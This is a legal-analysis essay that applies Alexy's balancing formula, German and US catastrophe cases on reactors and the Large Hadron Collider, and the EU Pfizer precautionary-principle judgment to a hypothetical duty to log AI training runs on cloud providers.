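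For cloud providers, the duty mainly means paperwork, as the tobacco labels did, so a light grade seems right. Customers have a stronger objection, because nobody suspects them of anything and the size and timing of a training run can reveal business plans, although the log leaves out the data and the model. Moderate is probably the fairest grade for them. At that grade, the duty fails if there is only warning evidence, is left to parliament if there is test evidence, and stands if there is incident evidence.

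The columns of the table are less secure than the rows. R₂ concerns the claim that the measure would protect life, not just the claim that a danger exists. A test may show that a model can help a novice make a pathogen without showing that a list of training runs would help anyone stop the novice. Incident evidence can have the same gap, for example if the model that caused the harm came from a developer whose work the authority already knew about. The authority therefore needs evidence on whether logging would help prevent the harm, as well as evidence on the danger from AI.

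R measures how reliable a premise is, not how probable the harm is. Engineers may know very reliably that a type of accident has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year. R₂ is then 1, and the remote accident counts as much as a certain one unless the judge lowers I₂ to reflect the odds. Alexy gives no rule for making this adjustment. Without the adjustment, research proving that the risk from AI was real but tiny would strengthen the case for the log, because it would replace a doubtful premise with a reliable one.

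The discount applies to both sides. If customers call the duty a serious intrusion because officials might misuse the register, they too are relying on a prediction. With R₁ at 1/2, the intrusion weighs only 2.

### A scale with a top

Once a disaster reaches the top grade, greater severity adds no weight. A chemical attack that kills 10,000 people and an epidemic that kills a billion both score 4. In an expected-value calculation, the epidemic would count 100,000 times as much if both were equally likely.

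The second law depends on this ceiling. Against a catastrophe with a score of 4, a light intrusion needs an R₂ of 1/4 to tie, a moderate one needs 1/2 and a serious one needs 1. Without a maximum score, a larger imagined disaster could make up for weak evidence, as it can in an expected-value calculation.

Differences in abstract importance can still shift the result. Suppose a court gives life a 4 and the customers' freedom to do business a 1. On warning evidence, the authority's side weighs 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4, which ties with a serious intrusion and outweighs any lesser one. If the court sees the log mainly as an intrusion on confidentiality and gives that right a 2, a serious intrusion outweighs the authority's side by 8 to 4. Lawyers for both sides would therefore have good reason to argue about which right the log restricts.

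Alexy also allows a finer scale of nine grades, which divides each of the three grades into three and doubles the value at each step, from 1 to 256. On this scale, life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street would be a very serious interference, valued at 256, with a very trivial reason behind it, valued at 1. He prefers doubling to equal steps because he thinks the power of rights should grow disproportionately as interferences become more severe.

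But moving to nine grades can change the outcome even when the intrusion and the evidence stay the same. A moderate intrusion in the middle of the scale scores 16 and a catastrophe scores 256. If warning evidence still has an R₂ of 1/4, the authority's side weighs 64 and wins, although it lost on the three-grade scale. Borowski notes that the reliability scale can have nine grades too, going down to 1/256. If warning evidence belongs at the bottom of that scale, the authority's side weighs 1 and loses.

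### Objections and Alexy's replies

This instability supports the objection that the formula is falsely precise. Alexy replies that the numbers only illustrate the structure of an argument. The real premises are judgements about intensity, importance and reliability, which lawyers cannot measure on a continuous scale. He also opposes using more than nine grades, because nobody can justify a classification they do not understand, such as "seriously slightly moderate". This answers the charge that he pretends to measure rights, but it does not help a judge whose result changes with the number of grades. She would do better to explain her judgements in words.

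The formula is more useful for showing what a court has assumed. When Germany's constitutional court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis, it accepted that the legislature's factual assumptions were uncertain but found them "maintainable", which Alexy grades as 1/2. The harm to public health could score at most 4, so the state's side weighed at most 2, and the ban could survive only if the interference with liberty was no more than moderate. By the same reasoning, if the abstract weights are equal, a court that upheld the logging duty on barely supported premises would have to call the intrusion light. Customers could then challenge that description.

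Another objection is that the values being weighed have no common measure. The confidentiality of a company's research and the survival of a city seem to have even less in common than an insult and a fine. Alexy answers that judges compare how much each value matters from the point of view of the constitution, and that lawyers who argue about the correct answer already assume they share that point of view. This answer is persuasive for ordinary cases but less so for extinction, since few constitutions were written with that possibility in mind.

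The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that balancing has no rational standards, so judges weigh either arbitrarily or by unreflective habit. Alexy, in *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*, replies that balancing has a rational structure, which his laws make explicit. The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer, in *Balancing, Subsumption, and the Constraining Role of Legal Text*, accepts this defence but points out that a judge can reason rationally and still face little external constraint. *Robert Alexy's balancing* calls Alexy's model indefensible because it lets judges assign weights without control and override the legislature. It proposes that legal scholars limit judges by working out groups of similar cases, but there are hardly any cases on AI catastrophes to group.

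Some critics accept Alexy's two laws but reject his equation. *From constitutional discretion to the positivist weight formula* argues that the equation does not express how the laws limit a decision maker's discretion, and proposes a replacement.

The ceiling also gives a terrible attack the same score as human extinction, which seems to miss something important. Alexy does not discuss extinction, but he says that the number of grades has no fixed upper limit as long as it does not become too high. A court could therefore add a fourth grade worth 8. Warning evidence would then give the authority's side 8 × 1/4 = 2, enough to defeat a light intrusion and tie with a moderate one. Anyone who thinks extinction is incomparably worse than other disasters will find a single doubling absurdly small, but each further doubling would bring back some of the weakness of expected value that the ceiling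 avoids. For a suspicionless measure based on warning evidence alone, keeping the ceiling seems better.

### How closely judges check the facts

Alexy based his reliability grades on three levels of review that the Bundesverfassungsgericht (1979) described in its co-determination judgment. The case concerned a 1976 law giving employees as many seats as shareholders on the supervisory boards of large companies, with a casting vote that normally left the shareholders slightly ahead. The challengers predicted that the law would stop companies from functioning properly. The court accepted that nobody could forecast the effects with confidence, because they depended on how well the two sides cooperated and on the future of the economy.

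It held that uncertainty does not prevent a legislature from passing even a far-reaching law, and that uncertainty does not exempt the law from review either. A prediction always contains a judgement of probability, and the state must be able to show what it rests on. How closely the court looks depends on the subject matter, on how far anyone can form a reliable judgement, and on the importance of the interests at stake. The legal publisher Haufe reproduces the court's list of earlier decisions at each level:

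- Under evidence review (*Evidenzkontrolle*), a prediction fails only if it is evidently wrong. The court's examples include the treaty between the two German states.
- Under plausibility review (*Vertretbarkeitskontrolle*), the legislature must have made a reasonable assessment of the material it could obtain. The examples include laws on the milling industry.
- Under intensified review, the judges examine the substance of the prediction closely. The examples include cases on pharmacies, abortion and life imprisonment.

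The co-determination law passed the middle level of review. This level required the legislature to exhaust the sources of knowledge available to it, a requirement the court described as more a matter of procedure. The legislature could point to more than 20 years of experience with equal representation in coal and steel, a commission's detailed report, and parliamentary hearings that had led to changes in the bill. The court added that if a prediction was acceptable when made but later proves wrong, the legislature must correct the law.

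For the logging duty, the first two factors favour leniency, because AI changes quickly and reliable forecasts are scarce. The third favours closer review. The court tolerated uncertainty in 1979 partly because neither life nor personal liberty was at stake, whereas an AI catastrophe would threaten life. A German court therefore seems likely to apply at least plausibility review. To pass it, a parliament would have to collect the available model evaluations, hear experts who doubt the danger, and study reporting duties in other countries. Warning evidence gathered and tested in this way might deserve an R₂ of 1/2, and a moderate intrusion would then tie in the balancing instead of failing.

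Borowski suggests matching the level of review to the severity of the intrusion: evidence review for light interferences, plausibility review for moderate ones and intensified review for severe ones. This fits the second law, but a court that does this can count the same doubt twice. A judge who has already rejected every premise that fails intensified review has little reason to discount the remaining premises for uncertainty as well.

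In *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court held that measures must meet the ordinary constitutional standards "in every respect" even in a pandemic, and it upheld the restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *'Situation of Extreme Danger'* explains that the court gave the legislature broad discretion but not "carte blanche". The restrictions took effect in a district two days after its seven-day infection rate passed 100, so officials and judges had a figure to check. A compute threshold also gives them a figure to check, but it does not measure harm.

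### Manifest error and the burden of doubt

EU courts apply the manifest error test when an institution has made a complex technical or economic assessment. The judges ask only whether the institution made an obvious mistake, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion, and do not repeat the assessment themselves. Borowski lists "without manifest error" among the phrases that signal limited review, and on its face the test resembles the most lenient German level of review.

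The manifest error test can be stricter in practice, because judges also examine the evidence. *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005) concerned a merger the European Commission had blocked because of what the merged company might do later. The CJEU said that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes everything relevant, and can support the conclusion. The quality of the evidence mattered especially because the predicted chain of cause and effect was hard to make out, as it is in most AI scenarios. A court applying this test would probably accept an authority's choice between two credible expert opinions, but it might not accept a decision that ignored a contrary test result. The Pfizer judgment applied the manifest error test to antibiotics in animal feed.

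Under either approach, the state must first show its reasons and evidence. If the facts are still unknown after that, proportionality as courts usually define it gives the government the benefit of the doubt. Borowski stresses that this is a substantive choice and that the structure of balancing does not dictate it. A constitution could instead require the benefit of a measure to outweigh its burden. The customers would then win every tie in the table, and even a light logging duty would fail if its premises were barely supported.

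The usual reason for favouring the government when the facts are uncertain is that an elected parliament has a better claim to decide than a court. This argument is weaker when parliament has hardly deliberated. Borowski thinks a rushed vote by a handful of members deserves less deference than a vote after thorough debate. An authority that imposed the log by emergency decree would have an even weaker claim to deference.

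Timing also affects what a court can know. Lex-Atlas' *final decisions on the federal emergency brake* observes that courts can be wiser than legislatures when they rule later, but can hardly claim better information when they rule soon after a measure begins. A court hearing a challenge to the logging duty in its first month would have roughly the evidence parliament had. Five years later, it could ask how often the log had helped officials find a dangerous project. If it never had, the customers could invoke the legislature's duty to correct its mistakes, and the authority could reply that the log had deterred such projects.

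## What courts did with remote catastrophes: reactors and a particle collider

Courts have ruled on disasters that had never happened and that most experts did not expect. The leading cases concern nuclear plants in Germany and the United States, and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that a few people feared would destroy the Earth. In these cases, citizens argued that the government had done too little to prevent a catastrophe, whereas customers challenging the example logging duty would argue that it had done too much.

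### Kalkar and the risk that everyone must bear

In December 1972, German authorities issued a first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor, which produces more plutonium than it burns, at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked. He lost, but on appeal the higher administrative court of North Rhine-Westphalia thought that parliament itself had to set more concrete rules for such a dangerous technology. *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978) summarises that court's view that the Act violated the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law insofar as it allowed fast breeders. The court referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court, which therefore had to decide who should set the acceptable risk, and how precisely, rather than how likely an accident was.

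In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Bundesverfassungsgericht upheld the Atomic Energy Act, which allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The judges compared this wording with two weaker formulas in other laws. If a law refers to generally recognised technical rules, officials need only find out what most practitioners think, and safety lags behind new technology. If it refers to the state of the art, a precaution can be compulsory before most practitioners have accepted it. The Atomic Energy Act went further by including scientific knowledge, so an operator could not excuse a missing precaution by saying that engineers did not yet know how to build it. The judges thought this open wording protected people better than fixed limits, which would soon be out of date.

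The court also said that the probability of an accident that officials may accept must be as low as possible, and must be lower the more serious the harm would be. This is less specific than an expected-value rule, under which an accident ten times as bad must be ten times less likely. The court's wording would also allow a rule that halved the acceptable probability for such an accident, or one that divided it by a thousand. The court gave no figure for any accident.

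The court also did not require a probability of zero. If experts regard the damage as practically impossible, the remaining doubt is residual risk. The court called this cutoff the threshold of practical reason. Uncertainty beyond it is unavoidable because human knowledge is limited, and all citizens must bear it. A residual risk is therefore a fear without enough scientific support, and a well-understood risk does not qualify just because it is small.

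The judges accepted that only the future would show whether the breeder reactor was useful or harmful. They left the decision to parliament and the government because the law offered no criteria for it. But where there could be reasonable doubt, all state bodies had to make every effort to recognise dangers in time. Parliament might also have to revisit its decision if circumstances changed.

Politicians kept arguing about the reactor. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission* (1982), from a parliamentary commission on nuclear policy, gave separate majority and minority recommendations on starting it. The builders finished the plant in 1985, but the government of North Rhine-Westphalia opposed nuclear power and the plant never received an operating licence. The project ended in 1991, and the reactor never produced any electricity.

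### Wyhl and theoretical doubts

The Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest court for disputes with public authorities, dealt with a more conventional reactor in its Wyhl judgment of December 1985. Local people had challenged the first construction permit for a plant at Wyhl, in the south-west, partly because they feared that the steel vessel around the reactor core might burst. A court in Freiburg ruled in their favour in 1977 because the design had no extra shell to contain such a burst. An appeal court reversed that ruling, and the Federal Administrative Court upheld the permit.

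The claimants lost, but the court widened the range of evidence that a nuclear authority must consider. It held that precaution covers more than the dangers engineers know from experience. If science can neither confirm nor rule out a causal link, the authority must still consider the possible harm, and must take "merely theoretical" considerations and calculations into account. German police law normally sets a higher threshold for recognising a danger, although Marburger (1981) notes in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem* that even a remote possibility of harm can exceptionally be enough.

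The same judgment limited what courts may do with that evidence. The executive assesses the risk, and judges check whether officials gathered enough information and made sufficiently cautious assumptions. Courts were still relying on this part of the judgment more than twenty years later. In 2008, the court hearing litigation over the Biblis nuclear plant cited Wyhl in a letter about the scope of its review. The claimants' lawyer, Rülle-Hengesbach, quotes the letter in her brief.

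Together, the two parts of Wyhl give a cautious authority considerable discretion. Most evidence warning of harm from AI consists of theoretical considerations, and an authority working under a similar statute could rely on them with little risk that judges would substitute a less cautious view. But the court in Wyhl was interpreting a statute for licensing plants known to be hazardous. A court would need a comparable provision to read the same duty of precaution into a law on cloud computing.

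### The collider in American courts

The fear about the collider came from theories of gravity that allowed its collisions to create microscopic black holes. Critics said such a black hole could survive and grow until it consumed the planet. Physicists answered with a series of arguments, each of which would hold even if the previous one failed. The machine might not make any black holes. If it did, they should evaporate at once through a process Stephen Hawking predicted. Even if Hawking was wrong, cosmic rays had caused similar collisions in the atmosphere throughout the Earth's history without harm.

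That comparison is incomplete, because black holes made by cosmic rays would mostly fly straight through the Earth, while some made in the collider could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap. Physicists therefore added an argument about white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast black holes. These stars could not have lasted if such black holes destroyed whatever they entered.

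In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop the collider. They alleged that it could end human life by creating a black hole, by starting a runaway reaction that turned the Earth into "strange" matter, or by producing a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole, that set off another runaway reaction. The American government submitted a safety review in which CERN, the European organisation that runs the collider, found no basis for concern. The judge also considered a brief from three physicists, Sheldon Glashow, Frank Wilczek and Richard Wilson.

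In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), a judge in the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case without deciding which side was right. The claimants relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an environmental study only before a "major Federal action", and the judge found that US involvement in the collider did not qualify. The United States had paid $531 million towards the collider, less than 10 percent of its $5.84 billion construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. At the hearing, the claimants disputed the extent of American influence but offered no substantial written evidence. They also invoked the European precautionary principle, but the judge held that it was not part of American law. She added that Congress had not passed the Act to let scientists continue their disagreements in federal court.

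Wagner appealed and lost again. The appeal judges, whose decision the physics magazine Symmetry reprinted in *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), ruled that he lacked standing, the real stake in a case that a claimant must have. He had to show a credible threat of harm, and the judges held that alleging "potential adverse consequences" showed only speculative fear. He also had to show that the defendant's conduct caused the threat and that a ruling would remove it. The American government did not control CERN, so its failure to write an environmental study could not cause the Earth's destruction, and an order against the government would not stop the collider.

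The finding on speculative fear is the only part of the American rulings that comes close to addressing the evidence, and the judges gave it two sentences. Someone suing an American agency for failing to restrain AI developers would probably face the same obstacle, at least if warnings were their only evidence. The ruling has almost no bearing on the agency's own power to act, because an agency does not need standing to issue a rule that Congress has authorised.

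### The German order on the collider

European opponents of the collider also went to court. Shortly before the launch in September 2008, the European Court of Human Rights refused to stop it, though Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported that the judges had yet to rule on a complaint about the right to life. German courts gave the issue its fullest treatment, in a case brought by a German citizen living in Zürich, about 220 kilometres from the collider. She asked them to make her government intervene at CERN, of which Germany is a member. She claimed that in the worst case the planet had less than five years left, and she wanted CERN to keep the collisions at energies that older machines had already used until someone had disproved the danger by experiment.

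The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) refused to hear her complaint, but first set out a test that would have helped a claimant with better evidence. Under that test, the greater the potential harm to life or health, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Scientists must be able to rule out, for practical purposes, that a research project will cause a disaster of apocalyptic size. If outsiders can follow the reasoning for how a catastrophe might happen, and scientists either discuss the possibility or cannot entirely rule it out, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state itself takes part in the dangerous activity, it must stop doing so.

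The claimant failed because she had not given a reasoned account of how the harm would come about. The judges identified several faults in her case:

- She distrusted established physical laws in general without engaging with the arguments that answered her.
- She relied on supporting ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", that by her own account nobody had published or even worked out in outline.
- She described chains of events specific to this experiment that nobody could check independently. The court feared that accepting such claims would let opponents block any research project by inventing a suitable disaster for it.
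- She asked the government to refute her warning, when it was for her to support it.

She also argued from the size of the harm, but the court replied that even the destruction of the Earth did not excuse her from showing at least a conceivable link between the experiment and the disaster. Unlike an expected-value calculation, the German test lets the size of the harm lower the required probability only after the claimant has explained how the harm could happen. The court's main finding, as translated in The Independent's *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*, was that she had no "coherent account" of how the disaster would happen.

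The judges distinguished the collider case from Kalkar. Everybody agreed that a reactor contained deadly radioactive material, and the dispute was over whether engineers could control it. In the collider case, the government denied that any danger existed, and even the minority of scientists who disagreed claimed only that nobody had refuted their theoretical models. The claimant continued her case in the ordinary courts, where a higher administrative court in Münster later found no objective reason to doubt the safety reports, according to Vice's *CERN Is Not Creating World-Destroying Black Holes, Court Rules*.

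Requiring a reasoned account is sensible, but it favours warnings about dangers that scientists already understand. Before 1974, a warning about chlorofluorocarbons would have failed because scientists knew of no mechanism for the harm. A warning that AI systems might escape control in some way nobody has imagined would fail for the same reason.

### Testing the experts instead of the physics

No court had examined the merits of the black hole argument when the American legal scholar Eric Johnson wrote about it, and he thought judges needed a way to do so. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) expected similar disputes about other technologies, including artificially intelligent machines. He thought judges' usual methods failed in such cases. Judges depend on expert witnesses, but every physicist who could testify had a personal stake, either in their career or in their own survival. Cost-benefit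 analysis also fails, because if the loss is infinite, any probability above zero outweighs every possible benefit. The case then depends on whether the judge believes the experts who say the probability is exactly zero.

Johnson proposes that judges examine how the experts reached their estimate, looking for defects in the underlying theory, mistakes in the scientific work, credulity or neglect among the people responsible for safety, and bias or outside influence. A judge can do much of this without training in physics, for example by asking who paid for a safety review, whether the reviewers had a career interest in the project, and how often the safety argument had changed.

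A short calculation explains why this matters for very small risks. The overall probability of disaster, P(D), depends partly on whether the experts' argument is sound:

P(D) = P(D if sound) × P(sound) + P(D if flawed) × P(flawed)

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that the chance of an error in the argument for the collider's safety can add more risk than the argument itself estimates. The quality of the reasoning can therefore matter more than the number it produces. Suppose the argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious error, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of error then adds a risk of 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the experts' figure.

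The weak point is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which Johnson's four inquiries do not supply. A mistake in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous. The inquiries are better at showing that a reassurance deserves less trust than at showing how much danger remains, so a court that used them to halt an experiment would still need some positive reason to fear it.

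*Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) presents this as an argument that courts must step in, if required, to stop experiments like the collider. The argument may be more useful when the government has already acted. If cloud customers challenged the logging duty, Johnson's questions would apply to the authority's experts as well as to the AI companies' own. An AI company has an interest in calling its model safe, but researchers whose funding depends on concern about AI have an interest too. The German judges would probably not go this far, because they leave scientific disputes to the executive. But they do ask whether officials used the available sources and made a responsible assessment, and evidence of bias or neglect is directly relevant to that.

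### A threat without a number

An American court looked more closely at the evidence in a case about spent nuclear fuel. The operator of the Diablo Canyon plant in California wanted to store used fuel in casks on site, and a citizens' group asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to study the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on the casks. The NRC refused, arguing that an attack was too remote from its licensing decision, that nobody could determine the risk, that the law did not require worst-case analysis, and that a public process was the wrong place for sensitive security information.

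In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the federal appeals court for the western states rejected all four reasons. It accepted that nobody could put a number on the risk but held that this did not justify ignoring it. The NRC could still study attackers' possible methods and weapons, the store's vulnerabilities and the effects of a radiation release. The NRC had also ordered nuclear plants to tighten security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which made it difficult to call the threat too speculative to examine.

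The citizens won only a study. The NRC did the study, found no significant effect on the environment and kept the licence in place, and the same court upheld this in 2011. In 2009, another federal appeals court had disagreed with the 2006 ruling, holding that licensing a plant was not a close enough cause of a terrorist attack. The Supreme Court told judges in 2025 to defer substantially to agencies in environmental reviews of this kind, so a similar claim would be harder to win now. The 2006 ruling's reasoning about numbers is still persuasive. An official can work out how someone might misuse an AI model, and what would follow, without knowing how often anyone will try.

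A German neighbour of a nuclear site obtained a stronger remedy. The Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberverwaltungsgericht (2013), the highest administrative court in Schleswig-Holstein, annulled the licence for a spent fuel store at Brunsbüttel. It found that officials had not properly investigated the risk of a deliberate airliner crash or an attack with modern anti-tank weapons. The judges still did not estimate the risk themselves, but they enforced the authority's duty to estimate it carefully.

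### Who sued for what

| Case | What the claimants wanted | What decided it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalkar (1978) | Revocation of a reactor permit | Parliament may accept residual risk | Act upheld |
| Wyhl (1985) | Annulment of a reactor permit | The executive assesses the risk, theoretical doubts included | Permit upheld |
| *Sancho* and appeal (2008, 2010) | A halt to the collider | Little American control, no standing | Dismissed |
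| German collider order (2010) | Government action to limit the collider | No reasoned account of the harm | Complaint not heard |
| *San Luis Obispo* (2006) | A study of terrorist attack | A missing probability is no excuse | Agency must study it |
| Brunsbüttel (2013) | Annulment of a storage licence | Officials investigated too little | Licence annulled |

Claimants won two of these cases. In both, everyone agreed that the radioactive material was dangerous, and the claimants objected to gaps in the authority's investigation. Every claimant who asked judges to prefer the claimant's own view of the risk lost.

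Those defeats do not limit what governments may do. The German judges refused to replace the executive's assessment with their own, and the same restraint would help an executive that took the danger more seriously. The 2010 order would not have prevented Germany from trying to persuade CERN's members to lower the collider's energy. At most, researchers might have invoked their constitutional freedom of research to object.

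But the defeats do not prove that governments may restrict people on similar evidence either. The woman in Zürich had to show that the state was failing to protect her, whereas cloud customers would have to show only that the log interferes with their rights. The state would then have to justify the log as proportionate. A state's discretion to tolerate a risk also does not imply that it may burden third parties to reduce that risk.

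The need for a reasoned account does carry over to the logging duty. The authority could probably give one for biological weapons on warning evidence alone. In that account, a model gives a novice instructions that he could not have found or understood alone, and he uses them to make a pathogen. Biologists can dispute each of these steps, whereas nobody could do that with an atto-quasar. An account of how AI might escape human control would have to be equally specific about which abilities a model needs and how it would get past its operators. If the authority can meet this requirement, the German duty to recognise possible dangers as early as possible gives it a good argument for a log, because a log's main purpose is to provide early knowledge.

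Test evidence would make AI cases look less like the collider case and more like the reactor cases. Once an evaluation shows that a model can carry out a dangerous task, the question becomes whether the developer can control the hazard, and on that question the Kalkar judges demanded the best possible protection. Companies could still argue that success in a test does not prove danger in the real world. An actual incident would largely answer that argument, but only for the kind of harm that occurred. If an AI system broke into a company's computers, that would prove little about whether AI could help cause an epidemic.

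## The EU precautionary principle and the Pfizer judgment

Unlike the people who sued over reactors and the particle collider, who wanted their governments to do more about a danger, companies usually sue because a government has done too much. The best-known EU case of this kind concerns an antibiotic in animal feed. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states make laws, banned virginiamycin as a feed additive, although nobody had proved that this use harmed people. Pfizer, the world's only producer, asked the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) to annul the ban. The court ruled against Pfizer in September 2002 and set out what an authority must know before it restricts a product because of an uncertain danger.

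The Council relied on the precautionary principle. The EU treaty named the principle only as a basis for environmental policy, but the courts also apply it to measures that protect human health. Garnett and Parsons (2017) note in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle in European Union* that it now also covers consumer safety.

### The ban and the advice against it

Farmers had long mixed low doses of antibiotics into feed to make animals gain weight faster on less food. From the 1970s many scientists warned that the practice encouraged resistant bacteria, which could reach people through food. Virginiamycin belongs to the streptogramins, a class of antibiotics that doctors use against some human infections. If resistance spread from farms to hospitals, doctors might lose the whole class. In 1997 and 1998 several expert bodies, including the World Health Organization,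 recommended ending the practice at once or in stages.

Denmark banned virginiamycin before the EU did. Its veterinary laboratory thought resistance could pass to people but conceded there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors did not yet treat patients with streptogramins. According to *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002), the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, then consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition. In July 1998 the committee found no "immediate risk to public health in Denmark" and said the Danish data did not justify a ban. It considered a full risk assessment impossible without figures on how much resistance came from livestock.

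A week later Denmark submitted a study on live rats, with new evidence that resistance could pass from animals to people. The committee replied only that the study added nothing new. The Council still banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics, and left four others on the market. In Court of First Instance (1999), an interim order, the court's president refused to suspend the ban while the case was pending, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh the protection of public health.

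### What an authority must show

The court held that a preventive measure cannot rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified. Because no one can prove that an additive carries no present or future risk, an authority could ban any additive if a bare possibility of harm were enough.

But the authority only has to show that the scientific data available at the time adequately support the claim that there is a risk. It does not have to prove that the danger is real or how serious it would be. Requiring proof would mean waiting for the harm, which the precautionary principle exists to avoid.

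For the wide range of cases between conjecture and proof, the court set mainly procedural requirements. The authority must first obtain a scientific risk assessment, in which experts identify and describe the hazard, assess people's exposure to it and characterise the resulting risk. Their advice must meet standards of excellence, independence and transparency. If the data are too poor for a full assessment, the authority may still act, at very short notice if necessary, provided the assessment is as thorough as the circumstances allow.

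The court left the decision about which risks are acceptable to political bodies, because the members of the scientific committee had scientific legitimacy but neither a democratic mandate nor political responsibility. The political body sets a threshold for the probability and seriousness of the harm, and it may consider how far the harm would extend, whether it would be reversible and whether it might appear late. An authority can therefore set a lower probability threshold for an irreversible harm than for a temporary one. The court did not say how much lower, so its test, like the one in the German Kalkar judgment, contains no formula.

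The main difference from the expected-value rule is that in *Pfizer* severity counts only after the authority has produced some data. On this point EU law also seems stricter than German nuclear law, which requires officials to take "merely theoretical" considerations into account. Like the woman who challenged the collider, an EU authority needs a reasoned account that outsiders can follow, but it also needs some scientific results to support that account.

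The authority may also reject its own experts' advice, but it must explain why, and its reasons must be "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". It needs this scientific support if it disputes the experts' facts. It can accept those facts and still find the risk intolerable, because that is a political judgement.

### Why the Council's evidence was enough

The Council met this standard partly with the committee's findings. The committee had accepted that constant exposure to an antibiotic favours resistant bacteria, but it disagreed about whether the evidence of transfer to people was good enough. The Council could also cite three studies on the link between growth promoters and resistance in humans. The judges refused to choose between the two scientific positions.

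Pfizer also argued that resistance, even if it spread, would do little harm. It said that Danish doctors had treated the relevant infections successfully, new antibiotics were on the way, and the resistant bacteria made only people with weak immune systems ill. The court answered that resistance was a worldwide problem and virtually irreversible, that doctors need several antibiotics to choose from, and that the Council could legitimately protect the most vulnerable patients. It also held that the Council was entitled to preserve streptogramins for future use, even though doctors seldom used them at the time.

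The rat study caused more difficulty because the Council had relied on it without proper scientific advice. The scientific committee's short reply did not count as advice, because the committee had not followed its own procedure or given reasons. A second committee, of member-state representatives, had also looked at the study, but it was not independent and did not publish its analysis. The judges excused the lack of advice as exceptional, finding that the earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's own comments had informed the Council well enough.

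The judges went further in the parallel case on bacitracin zinc, another of the banned antibiotics. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (Court of First Instance, 2002), the manufacturer complained that the Council had never obtained the scientific committee's opinion on its product. Hardly anyone had studied whether resistance to bacitracin zinc could pass to people. The Council's witnesses said the mechanism was probably similar for all antibiotics, while Alpharma's said each antibiotic was different. But when the judges questioned one of Alpharma's own experts, he accepted that an authority assessing the risk could reasonably draw on experiments with the other antibiotics. The court upheld the ban on that basis, even though it found that the regulation had overstated the evidence on bacitracin zinc itself.

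This reasoning would help an AI authority, because developers release new models every few months and an authority that had to start again with each one would always be late. *Alpharma* suggests that the authority may use tests of earlier models to assess a new one of the same kind, if most experts accept that the mechanism is likely to be the same. An AI company would answer, like Alpharma, that its product is different. It might have a stronger case than Alpharma's, because two language models of similar size can differ in their training data and safeguards, whereas two antibiotics of one class share a known biology.

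### Proportionality and the producer's losses

The court was much more lenient about the ban's burdens. Because the treaty gives EU lawmakers wide discretion in agricultural policy, the court would annul the ban as unsuitable only if the ban was manifestly inappropriate. The Spanish text of the judgment, the Tribunal de Primera Instancia's *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), provides the fullest record of this part.

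On suitability, Pfizer said that the main cause of resistance was doctors' overuse of antibiotics, which a ban on feed additives would not change. The judges replied that action on human medicine would complement the ban but not replace it. Two European trade associations supporting Pfizer, from the animal health and feed additive industries, predicted that banning growth promoters would make animals ill and lead vets to prescribe more antibiotics. Sweden's 1986 ban on these additives provided some evidence. Swedish farmers had serious problems for about three years, but then improved hygiene, and their total use of antibiotics fell. Productivity recovered except in pig farming, where it stayed 2 percent lower. The judges acknowledged that farms in Denmark, the Netherlands and France were more crowded than Sweden's, and that the effects in those countries might be worse.

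Imported meat was another gap, since foreign farmers could go on using virginiamycin. Imports amounted to only 2.3 percent of EU meat production. The court agreed with Pfizer that the small volume did not make the risk insignificant, but allowed the Council to deal with European farms first and study imports later.

The example logging duty has a similar gap, because developers can rent computers outside the EU. The comparison with imported meat helps the duty's supporters only partly. The judges treated the risk from imports as separate from the risk on European farms, so a ban at home reduced the total risk. But a developer who moves a training run abroad moves the risk with it, so the logging duty would not reduce that risk. The authority would have to show that enough developers would stay in the EU.

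At the necessity step, Pfizer argued that the Council could have chosen a milder measure. It could have waited for the studies under way, as the American and Australian authorities had done, had vets monitor how much virginiamycin animals ate, changed the age limit for treated animals, or phased the product out. The court rejected the argument for waiting because resistance had been growing faster, fewer new antibiotics were reaching the market, and the damage was practically irreversible. The court also held that other countries' choices did not show that the ban was disproportionate, because societies differ in the risks they accept. Pfizer had not shown that the remaining options would protect human health.

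Pfizer therefore carried the burden of showing that a milder measure would work. This is a heavy burden when the facts are uncertain, because the lack of data makes it hard to prove either the danger or that the alternative would work.

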